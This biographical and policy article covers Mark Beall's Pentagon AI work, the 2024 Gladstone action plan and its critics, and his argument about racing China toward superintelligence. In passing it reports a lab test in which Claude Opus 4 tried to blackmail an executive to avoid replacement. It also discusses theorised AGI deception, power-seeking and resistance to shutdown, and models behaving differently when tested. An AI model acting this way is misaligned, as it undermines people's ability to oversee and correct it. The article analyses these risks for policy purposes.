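# Mark Beall on advanced AI, national security and competition with China

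## From Pentagon AI policy to warnings about AGI

Mark Beall is an American policy specialist who led strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Defense Department set up in 2018 to speed the military's adoption of AI. He later co-founded Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, and is now president of the AI Policy Network (AIPN), a nonprofit that lobbies Washington to prepare for AI as capable as people. At JAIC he spoke in public about how the armed forces could learn to use AI. Since early 2024 he has mostly spoken about the catastrophes AI might cause.

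Beall (2025) told a committee of the House of Representatives on 25 June 2025 that the United States is in two AI races with China. One is a familiar contest between great powers for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wants America to win it. The other is a race toward machines far more capable than any human, which he says "cannot be won – only survived". So he wants the US government to keep American technology from China and get AI to its own soldiers faster, while staying open to a narrow agreement with China on superintelligence.

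### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, defined AGI at the same hearing as also being able to act without human intervention (transcript in House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human. The companies that hope to reach AGI plan to pursue superintelligence afterwards, according to *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

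Beall does not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In a talk to technologists in Washington on 31 May 2025, available as *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), he spoke of a race toward superintelligence "or AGI itself" and said that America could only survive the AGI race. Less than four weeks later, he gave the House committee nearly the same sentence, with "superintelligence" in place of "AGI".

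*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, steer or shut down an AI system. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the committee a small laboratory example. Anthropic's researchers had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional firm and read emails implying that the firm would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark stressed that the set-up was extreme and that the company had not seen such behaviour in the real world.

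A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run these models. Beall told the committee that competition in AI is fundamentally competition for computing resources, which is why his proposals often involve chips. But he thinks AGI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, despite its dependence on compute. In the May talk, he said that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, whereas the chips, electricity and expertise needed for AGI already exist in dozens of facilities around the world.

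### Before JAIC

Beall worked on regional policy and counterterrorism before he turned to AI. The fullest record of these years is ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, a biography that the association of government and industry technologists published while he was at JAIC. He held several posts in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Pentagon's civilian policy staff, where he covered the Middle East and South Asia, homeland defence, security cooperation and counterterrorism. He then became a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and worked on great-power competition, emerging technology and military innovation.

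Exact dates for these jobs are hard to establish. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*, a biography written while he ran Gladstone, lists more than 17 years of experience in government and industry. He had left Gladstone by March 2024, so he must have started his career by about 2007. BootstrapLabs' *Mark Beall*, another biography from his time at JAIC, omits the special assistant post, so ACT-IAC is the only source for its place in the sequence.

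In both of his 2025 speeches, Beall recalled sitting in his Pentagon office in 2018, before JAIC existed, and watching Xi Jinping's New Year address. He noticed *The Master Algorithm*, a book on machine learning by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, on the shelf behind Xi, and took it as a very clear sign that the leadership in Beijing was serious about AI.

The recollection is accurate. Xi's greeting for 2018 went out on 31 December 2017, and the World Economic Forum's *Why the world should pay attention to Xi Jinping's bookshelf* (2018) mentions the book, along with a second one on AI, Brett King's *Augmented*. Observers study the decor of Xi's office every year about as closely as the speech, so the books are unlikely to have been there by accident. China's state press drew the same lesson as Beall. *Xi's bookshelf illustrates goal of developing AI powerhouse* (An, 2018) covered both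 books in China Daily two weeks after the broadcast. However, the anecdote is evidence only about the first of Beall's two races. It is a good reason to think that Beijing wanted to lead in AI and wanted others to know it, but it does not show whether anyone there was aiming at superintelligence.

### What JAIC was for, and what Beall did there

Pentagon leaders created JAIC in June 2018 to help develop AI for use across the department, according to C4ISRNET's *A new problem for artificial intelligence* (2019). Its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had previously run Project Maven, which brought AI into the collection of intelligence from drones and other platforms. In a 2019 statement to Congress, Shanahan described AI as a potential "enabling layer across nearly everything".

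The early projects were more modest than that, and none involved AI that anyone could lose control of in the sense that Beall now means. One was predictive maintenance, which means estimating when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it in time. Major Daniel Tadross, who worked on it, told a conference in June 2019 that the team had begun with the department's entire aircraft maintenance system, found it far too complex for AI to make any difference, and had to pick one piece of it. By September 2020, according to a Department of Defense account, JAIC had built a dashboard that predicted logistics needs for US Northern Command and was turning to tools that would help front-line commanders make decisions.

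Published sources give different titles for Beall's job. C4ISRNET introduced him in 2019 as chief of strategic engagement and policy, and BootstrapLabs used the same title. ACT-IAC listed him as "Chief of Strategy and Policy". Later biographies describe him as a director. Thunderbird calls him the first director of JAIC's Strategy and Policy Directorate, the Institute for Security and Technology calls him "inaugural Director of AI Strategy and Policy", and the Federation of American Scientists calls him the "inaugural Pentagon AI Policy Director".

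The titles from Beall's time in office deserve the most weight. He was Chief of Strategic Engagement and Policy in 2019 and, probably after that, Chief of Strategy and Policy. This order is inferred from two descriptions of his duties. ACT-IAC's includes AI talent across the department, which became a JAIC theme in 2020, while BootstrapLabs' has outreach to industry and universities instead. "First director of the Strategy and Policy Directorate" fairly describes the same job. "Pentagon AI Policy Director" overstates his role, since it suggests authority over AI policy for the whole department, and Beall ran AI policy for one office within it.

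His responsibilities at that office were nonetheless broad. According to both JAIC biographies, he was in charge of technical policy, strategy and communications, and relations with other agencies and countries. The best first-hand evidence of how he saw the work comes from his remarks at the AI World Government conference in Washington on 26 June 2019, which C4ISRNET reported five days later.

Beall began there from what he called "a place of humility". AI was not central to the department's organisation, he said, so it had to ask industry to teach it how to use the technology responsibly. He then explained why the department had written an AI strategy before a data strategy, although machine learning depends on data and the reverse order would have been more natural. The reason, he said, was that "data is not sexy". The department needed what he called a burning platform, an emergency vivid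 enough to make an organisation act, and AI could serve as one where data could not. Now that it had won attention, the department had to change its culture, which for Beall began with treating data as a strategic asset.

The "we" in those remarks could lead readers to credit Beall with the department's work. The AI strategy was the department's, and neither of his JAIC biographies names him as its author, but they do support the claim that he led strategy for the office that had to help carry it out. JAIC also sponsored an outside assessment of how well placed the department was in AI, which the research institute RAND published as Tarraf's *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

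His claim to the AI education strategy is stronger. Congress had required the strategy by law, and JAIC and the Pentagon's chief information officer issued it in 2020. In it, the Department of Defense (2020) called for both world-class AI practitioners and "targeted upskilling across the entire DoD workforce". Thunderbird credits Beall with leading the strategy's design and implementation. He could believably have led the design, since AI talent was part of his brief. But implementing it across the whole workforce was a job for the department, and a biography on the website of a school where he taught is weak evidence that he led that too.

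Beall's directorate was responsible for international affairs, but the department had already made cooperation with allies part of its AI strategy, according to CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*. The public face of JAIC's diplomacy was its director, Shanahan. In January 2020, he went to NATO headquarters in Brussels and called for "digital-age cooperation and interoperability" between the United States and the alliance, MeriTalk reported.

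The Pentagon later merged JAIC into its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which has since become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI of every kind, so the new name does not refer to ASI as Beall uses the term. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that experts wanted the office to tell the public more about its work.

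### From adopting AI to losing control of it

After leaving the Pentagon, Beall worked at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and then became co-founder and chief executive of Gladstone AI. In October 2022 the State Department commissioned the firm to write an action plan on AI risks, which Beall co-wrote. He left Gladstone shortly before the plan's release in March 2024 to start a super PAC, a political fundraising group, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. By June 2025 he was AIPN's president of government affairs, handling its dealings with Congress and the executive branch. The Institute for Security and Technology now lists him as AIPN's president.

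Beall's concerns about AI changed over time. In 2019 he said the problem was that the Defense Department did not know how to use AI and managed its data poorly. In January 2024, while still at Gladstone, he wrote on X that "common sense safeguards are needed urgently before we get an AI 9/11". In a May 2025 talk to technologists, he said that once a superintelligence escapes human control "no army can defeat it, no firewall can contain it", and that, as far as is currently known, nobody can build advanced AI that people can reliably steer.

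Beall still supports military adoption of AI. In the May talk, he asks for a Defense Department "twice as lethal at half the cost" and for an end to the bureaucratic barriers that keep AI from soldiers and intelligence officers. He also still thinks Washington must learn from the technology industry. In 2019 he wanted firms to teach the Pentagon, and by 2025 he wanted technologists to join the government in positions of authority, because he regarded the gap in understanding between Silicon Valley and Washington as perhaps the greatest strategic threat to good decisions about AGI. But he now also sees the industry as the source of the danger, and he wants the government to be able to look inside it.

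Beall did not explain this change in either of his 2025 speeches, and there seems to be no first-hand account of it elsewhere. He came closest near the end of the May talk, when he told the audience that he was in his last year at a military high school on 11 September 2001 and that "the war on terrorism shaped who I became". He spent a lot of time in Afghanistan and studied how the government had failed to connect the warnings before the attacks. He concluded that officials had lacked imagination rather than data or expertise, and he fears the same failure over AGI. This background explains the form of his worry but not its timing, because he had the same background in 2019, when he was talking about data.

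In the same talk, Beall said that many people concerned about AGI used to think it dangerous even to raise the subject in Washington, for fear of speeding up its development, and that as a result many officials never heard of the possibility or discounted it. That could describe a JAIC official in 2019, but Beall did not apply it to himself. The change came sometime between his conference remarks of June 2019 and his post of January 2024, and the State Department's commission suggests that it was under way by late 2022.

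A sceptic might recall the burning platform. Beall once openly explained that his department had put AI ahead of data because AI would rally people, and he now speaks of a thousand days and of standing at the Rubicon. This is a reason to check his deadlines and analogies against other evidence, but not to doubt his sincerity. In 2019 he also believed that the Pentagon had a real problem, and he was looking for words that would make it act.

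## The 2024 action plan for the State Department and its critics

Beall first turned his fear of losing control of AI into detailed policy in the action plan he co-wrote at Gladstone AI. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose work includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, commissioned the plan. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, Gladstone's other founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing officials since 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another department's job. In late 2021 the brothers found the bureau, which put out a tender in October 2022 after briefings from Jeremie Harris and Beall. Gladstone, a firm of four people, won the $250,000 contract, which public records date to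 November.

The bureau wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The State Department did not respond when TIME asked what it had decided. Gladstone had helped create the demand for the report it later wrote, and parts of the plan recommend heavy spending on teaching officials about AI, which is Gladstone's business. Both facts are relevant to the firm's claim to be a neutral adviser, though neither makes the analysis wrong.

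*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), dated 26 February 2024, drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations and the leading AI companies, where some of the contacts were informal. The first page has a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. In a 2025 comment, Edouard Harris, the lead author, recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing words like "extinction" and even "AGI".

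### Two dangers

The plan deals with two risks. One is *weaponization*, the use of AI to do harm on a very large scale. The examples include systems that find unknown software flaws by themselves, run disinformation campaigns or help design biological weapons. VentureBeat reported that no AI system could fully carry out such attacks at the time, though there were early signs of progress.

The second risk is loss of control. The authors thought an AGI with the wrong goals would be dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer". A system that is very good at reaching goals will find strategies its makers did not foresee, and for most goals the most effective strategies probably involve gaining power. Even without being hostile, the system might deceive people or stop them from switching it off.

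The authors admitted that they had no direct evidence that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely, according to Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. They relied on theory, guided by experiments on weaker systems. Laboratory results have appeared since, such as the blackmail test Jack Clark described to Congress, but that test also involved a model well short of superintelligence.

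The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, largely agreed with the action plan but thought it too narrow. The plan covered loss of control only as a technical failure, in which a system ends up with goals its makers did not intend. Mowshowitz argued that people could also give up control gradually and on purpose, because whoever hands more decisions to AI will beat competitors who do not.

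### The five lines of effort

Harris and his co-authors arranged their proposals in five "lines of effort". The executive branch would carry out the first within one to three years. It would create an AI Observatory to follow developments, impose interim safeguards on developers, set up a task force to oversee them, and control the supply chain for advanced AI, including through export controls. Harris and his co-authors named four laws, including the Defense Production Act, that might give the president the necessary authority. If the laws did not apply, the government would ask companies to follow the safeguards voluntarily and to pause at a set level of computing power. Mowshowitz thought the major companies would refuse without much stronger evidence.

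The plan's second line of effort was to prepare the government itself. Officials would get training, agencies would form working groups, and planners would write contingency plans for particular scenarios. The government would also agree on a list of warning signs that an AI incident was coming. This part of the plan is the closest to the lesson Beall took from 11 September 2001.

Under the third line, the government would pay for safety research and develop technical standards. The plan proposed that some of this research use open models, some use companies' private models, and some be classified. It acknowledged that an evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can never prove that it lacks one, and that a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

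The fourth line was the most ambitious and would need Congress to act. A new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would write rules and license the development and deployment of advanced models. Developers would face civil liability if they failed to take proper care, including in securing their models, and criminal penalties for the worst violations. The regulator would also have emergency powers to suspend licences and, in the extreme case, halt AI development generally. Companies could sue for their losses if the halt later proved unjustified.

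The last line of effort would extend these rules abroad through a treaty, an International AI Agency to check compliance, and supply-chain controls run with allies. The authors also wanted the government to explore licensing chip exports only where the chips could reveal their use in large training runs. They hoped for a global agreement while restricting China's access to AI, and Mowshowitz found nothing in the plan about why China would sign or what would happen if it did not. The authors did acknowledge that nobody yet had a reliable way to verify compliance.

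### The compute thresholds and open weights

The action plan bases the strictness of its rules on what it calls an *AI breakout timeline*, the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current best. As an example, it describes rules under which training an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would take at least 18 months even on worst-case assumptions.

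Some arithmetic shows how tight this is. Mowshowitz cites an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Doing that in 18 months would take about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which a thousand Nvidia H100 chips could deliver at a little under half their rated speed. Fewer chips would be enough if training methods improved.

Mowshowitz also sets out the example tiers. Tier 2 would begin at 10²³ training operations, and its developers would have to test their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. A score of 70% would move a model up to Tier 3, which otherwise begins at 10²⁴. The authors feared that a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, could endanger national security and could never be undone. Mowshowitz took this to mean that developers could not publish the weights of Tier 3 models. Tier 4 would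 begin at 10²⁵, and nobody could train a model in it for the time being because of the risk of losing control of it. The voluntary pause in the fallback version would come at 10²⁶.

TIME described the ban's example cap as just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but by Mowshowitz's figures both models would already be over it. The two accounts probably rely on different estimates, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Either way, training the next generation of models would have been illegal until the regulator raised the limit.

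The action plan recommended that the government "urgently" consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety guardrails, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

### The critics and the replies

Much of the early criticism concerned an estimate of how likely AI was to cause "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Some technical sources consulted for the plan had given answers ranging from 4% to 20%. Harris (Krietzberg does not specify which brother) later wrote on X that only "5-10" people had been asked. He called the 20% somewhat anomalous but added that those working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment on the report but endorsed a post on X that VentureBeat took to be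 about how unscientific the survey was. Someone replied to that post that a Twitter poll would give more representative data.

This criticism is right about the statistic, because ten people chosen by the interviewers cannot represent a profession. Harris's reply conceded that the sample was small but did not defend the method. The question was also vague. As Mowshowitz pointed out, an election can have global and irreversible effects too. He also objected that the alarming quotations from laboratory staff came from only three of about 200 people, and he wanted to know what share of the others agreed. But the recommendations rest mainly on the argument about power-seeking and on the companies' stated aim of building AGI, so removing the statistic would change little.

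William Falcon, chief executive of the open-source tool developer Lightning AI, objected on X to what he took to be TIME's claim that open-source AI would cause extinction, though TIME had not reported that. He called the claim "very silly" and said that closed models were more likely to cause extinction. His point about closed models fits the plan better than he suggested, because its licences and compute cap would most affect the companies with the largest models, most of which were closed. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that he and his colleagues had spent a long time looking for an alternative to restricting it. He told VentureBeat that the risks would outweigh the benefits as models became more powerful.

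Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raised a more practical objection to the open-weights proposal. He sympathised with the concern but asked whether a ban would simply move the open-source community to Europe.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, questioned the authors' outlook. She pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the "paperclip maximizer" a very deep and interesting question. This is a thought experiment about an AI that converts everything it can into paperclips because that is its only goal. Harris was discussing his own experiments on how much power simulated agents gather. He suggested that a paperclip maximizer would first accumulate power and then use it to pursue its goal, and he proposed a small experiment to test this.

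The quotation therefore shows that Harris took the scenario seriously enough to study it, which is no argument against his conclusions. But it also shows that he had firm views on the subject before the State Department hired him. In defence, Jeremie Harris said that the department had asked Gladstone to be a "neutral source of expert technical analysis", that the firm had taken no outside funding, and that it had no ties to organisations with a stake in the outcome. This addresses the suspicion of hidden backers, but not the concern that the authors had already made up their minds.

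Mowshowitz, who supported the general design, made the most detailed case against the thresholds. He thought the ban should begin no lower than 10²⁷ operations and more realistically at 10²⁸. He argued that the plan's example figures would outlaw models already in use, gravely harm American competitiveness and push development overseas. Edouard Harris replied beneath his essay that all the numbers were illustrations of how a regulator could set consistent limits, and that the plan included several disclaimers saying so. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway.

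Harris's reply addresses only the particular figures. Any compute threshold has a further problem, because developers keep learning to get more from the same compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk that may weaken as algorithms improve. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

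As training becomes more efficient, a regulator would have to keep lowering its compute limits to hold the danger constant. To deal with this, the action plan proposes a regulator that could raise or lower the limits. It also suggests that the regulator might block the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though it says this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay thought it very unlikely that any government would keep lowering the limits. Another noted that a cap would itself give researchers a strong reason to do more with less compute.

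Other critics rejected the plan's forecast about AGI. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that AGI was still a long way off and that there was "a lot of hype". But he considered the plan's five lines of effort good ways forward and praised its security proposals. Much of the plan can be justified without the forecast. Better protection for model weights is worthwhile even if theft is the only danger, though a ban on training is hard to justify unless loss of control is a real possibility.

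### Americans for AI Safety

Gladstone released the plan on 11 March 2024. On the same day Beall, who had already left the firm, launched Americans for AI Safety with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked in the early Tea Party movement. Beall called it "to our knowledge, the first AI safety Super PAC". A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group told TIME that it wanted to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and to see Congress pass a law on it by the end of the year.

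VentureBeat found it strange that Beall's political action committee (PAC) launched on the same day as an apparently non-political report he had co-written. Jeremie Harris, responding for Gladstone, said that the PAC was entirely independent and that Gladstone had no part in deciding when it would launch.

Beall said that Gladstone "did a great service with its academic paper" but that "now, the real work begins", and he called on Congress to pass a first law. He also stressed that the PAC was bipartisan and said he hoped for a diverse group of funders. His statements are compatible with Harris's, because Harris denied only that Gladstone had influenced the date. But Beall had co-written the report, and it is hard to believe that he chose the date without its release in mind. Using a report's publicity to launch a campaign is common in politics, but it made a paper commissioned as neutral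 analysis look to some readers like the opening of a campaign.

Beall said the PAC had secured initial investments and planned to raise millions of dollars, but it did not disclose any commitments. It is unclear how much the PAC eventually raised or what it spent the money on. The PAC missed its main target, since Congress did not pass the kind of AI safety law the PAC wanted in 2024. Steinhauser went on to found and run the Alliance for Secure AI, which opposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, according to *Alliance for Secure AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the group.

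Much larger sums came later from other organisations. By June 2026, Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three PACs, had raised $80 million to support AI safeguards, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

### What became of the proposals

Allen had told TIME that Washington was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs without an outside shock, and he has been right so far. Congress has created neither the regulator nor the liability regime, and no federal law caps training compute. President Biden's executive order on AI had set a milder rule, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* recounts.

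The European Union wrote a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations into law, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. The plan's example ban would have started at the same threshold, but in Europe crossing it only brings a model under regulatory scrutiny.

The closest American equivalent to licensing is voluntary. Under a Trump executive order, security agencies use a classified test of cyber capabilities to identify "covered frontier models". Participating developers are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This gives officials the early look that the action plan called for, but it is much weaker than a licence.

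Federal policy on open weights went in the opposite direction. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, but wanted to keep the option for future models. A year later, the federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

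Export controls have had the most erratic history. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed global rules on access to advanced chips, and Trump later rescinded them, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lawfare described this as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The Commerce Department lifted the control less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

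While the controls were in force, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. Z.ai must have been developing the model long before the directive, so the controls can explain only the advertising. But the episode supports Allen's doubt about how far American law can reach, because Washington could not stop a Chinese company from offering a model to the foreigners it had cut off from two American ones.

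## Two races: competing with China without losing control of AI

As Mowshowitz noted, the 2024 action plan gave China no reason to sign its global agreement. Beall came closer to giving one in 2025, when he divided the rivalry with China into two races and argued that both countries could lose one of them.

He made this argument in the talk that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published on 31 May, and again on 25 June before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The hearing's title included the words "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and the chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by declaring a new Cold War. Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, testified first. Mahnken (2025) warned in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* that America could fail by letting its fears slow it down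 or by letting China take its innovations. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that America had to win and also get safety right, and only Beall argued that part of the contest was not really between nations.

### The argument

Beall wants America to win the economic and military race because he thinks Beijing would use dominance in AI to build an international order based on control. He overstated China's progress in the May talk when he said that Chinese breakthroughs had erased the American lead. Clark (2025) reported in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 models were about six months behind the American frontier on some of Anthropic's national security tests when they came out.

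He calls the race toward superintelligence "humanity against time", because people have to learn to control such a system before someone builds it. In May he guessed that perhaps three years were left, or 1,000 days, which would run out in late February 2028. He was more careful before the committee, where he said the timelines were unknown.

Beall said in May that conflating the two races "invites catastrophe". He did not explain how, but presumably the danger is that a government that sees superintelligence as one more prize will be tempted to cut short the work of making it controllable. In an ordinary contest, caution puts a country at a disadvantage unless its rival is cautious too. But finishing first would not benefit a country if nobody could control the result.

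This conclusion depends on the premise that nobody could control a superintelligence. If American engineers could control one, building it first would give the United States enormous power, and the race would have a winner. Beall does not always keep to this premise. In written testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he warned of an existential crisis if any nation built ASI, "particularly a hostile nation", and of systems "in the wrong hands or without guardrails". But a system in the wrong hands is dangerous because someone does control it. Misuse and loss of control are both reasonable worries, but only loss of control supports the claim that being ahead would not make a country safer.

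### Loss of control and the red line

Beall's main technical reason for expecting loss of control is that an AI system's rules emerge from training and are not written line by line by developers. He told the committee that such systems are grown rather than built, that the process is "alchemy", and that nobody can break a system open and reason through its details. A superintelligence trained this way could end up with the unintended goals that the action plan warned about. He compared the intelligence gap between such a system and people to the gap between people and snails.

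"Alchemy" overstates how little researchers understand about AI. They study what happens inside models, and Beall wants the government to pay for much more of this work. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that their methods are not yet good enough to rely on.

Beall also appeals to the fears of the people building AI, who he says are buying remote bunkers. This claim had little support at the hearing, where Beall named no buyers and Krishnamoorthi displayed a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. The builders' public warnings are better evidence of their fears. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Such warnings show that some people in the industry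 share its critics' fear, but they cannot establish how likely a loss of control is.

Incidents since the hearing support Beall's view that the government needs to see what happens inside the laboratories before a product comes out. According to MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved had not been released. These incidents were far less serious than a permanent loss of control.

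Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Beall for the red line that China must not cross. Beall's answer would apply to any country. He said the danger starts when an AGI-level system can "build itself and build its successors". This is the extreme form of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next generation of AI. Clark gave the committee the clearest reason to fear this when he said that nobody would want the next system to be designed by one that occasionally attempts blackmail.

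There may be no clear point at which AI research becomes automated, however. Anthropic had tested how much various models could speed up the training of another AI model. According to Clark, its model from October 2024 achieved a median speedup of about 26%, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, achieved 200%, and an experienced human engineer achieved 400%. A government would have to decide where on that scale AI goes from helping with research to controlling it. Beall did not specify that point or say that anyone should stop there. He said only that by then the government should be testing systems and have staff who understand them.

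Some people doubt that crossing the line would lead quickly to superintelligence. On the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, argues that even a brilliant system needs time to gather data and run experiments before it can discover anything new. This argument is strong for biology or engineering but weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers, though they still need a great deal of computing power.

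### War on the way to AGI

Beall also fears that the race could start a war before anyone builds AGI. He said in the May talk that if governments believe the first country to build it will gain a permanent advantage, those falling behind will be tempted to attack. They might bomb data centres, assassinate leading scientists or sabotage training runs with cyber weapons. They might also fight over Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced chips. He was alarmed by talk in the industry of "pivotal acts", in which the owner of an AGI uses it to disable everyone else's. A country that expects such an act has a further reason to strike first. He proposes military deterrence alongside Britain, as well as diplomacy.

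CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) disputes the belief behind these fears, arguing that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power and might not succeed. But governments can start wars over mistaken beliefs, and CNAS agrees that the race could make conflict more likely. It also recommends an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Mahnken said at the hearing that war could also start if Chinese leaders wrongly trusted AI's advice on how to win.

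Beall's argument could either discourage or encourage an attack on a rival that is about to get AGI. A government persuaded that AGI brings no lasting advantage has less reason to attack, but one persuaded that anyone's superintelligence could kill its citizens has more reason to, because it must stop the rival from finishing. Beall's warning is therefore safe to spread only if the two countries also have some peaceful way to restrain each other.

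### From a grand bargain to a narrow dialogue

Beall described that peaceful way differently each time. In the May talk he said "we probably need a grand bargain with the Chinese" and called for an AGI treaty, which he thought Trump might be uniquely placed to negotiate. He attached no conditions. The treaty would have to be in place before the technology arrived, since he also said that no treaty could bind a superintelligence that had escaped.

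The written testimony is more tentative. Beall wrote that "we may need a treaty" and that America should be open to a narrow dialogue with China on superintelligence. If the two countries could verify each other's compliance, "then maybe there could be a deal". He also wrote in the testimony that the superintelligence race can only be survived.

When he spoke to the committee, he left out both that line and the treaty. He told the members he was not proposing to befriend Beijing, but said that if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, America should consider a narrow dialogue on reducing the risks. With suitable verification, he said, there could be room to discuss guardrails for superintelligence.

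Each time, Beall promised that America would outcompete China and wanted to channel the competition "away from mutual destruction". The softer wording is probably due in part to the audience, a committee that exists to confront the Chinese Communist Party.

The new condition about timing is harder to explain as tact, and it fits badly with the rest of his argument. He told the same hearing that people always respond to exponential change either too early or too late, and he had said in May that events would move beyond human control once AGI emerged. By his own account, talks that wait until uncontrollable systems are imminent would probably start too late.

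### The 2026 trip and the official talks

Beall did not wait for that condition before going to China in April 2026 to discuss loss of control. He went with Steven Kelly, a former White House official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, and Karson Elmgren, a China researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. According to the only detailed account of the trip, their own *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they arrived in Shanghai on 22 April and left Beijing six days later, after speaking at a forum in each city and meeting privately with researchers, officials and people from industry.

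Beall drew on Western and Confucian thought to argue for restraint and stewardship. Elmgren explained how developers might use layers of monitoring, some of it by AI, to oversee systems too complex for people to supervise alone. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of AI. The three concluded that there was a basis for a structured dialogue, but they named no Chinese participant and reported no Chinese position, so it is hard to judge how much agreement they found. They also did not claim to have prompted any official policy. While they were still in China, news came out that AI would be on the agenda of the May summit between Trump and Xi.

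At that summit, the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the previous official one was in May 2024. It went badly, with the Americans sending technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese sending foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). This time Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, urged both sides to "check brakes before setting off", which the newsletter aisafetychina interpreted as a hint at a wider agenda.

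In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI".

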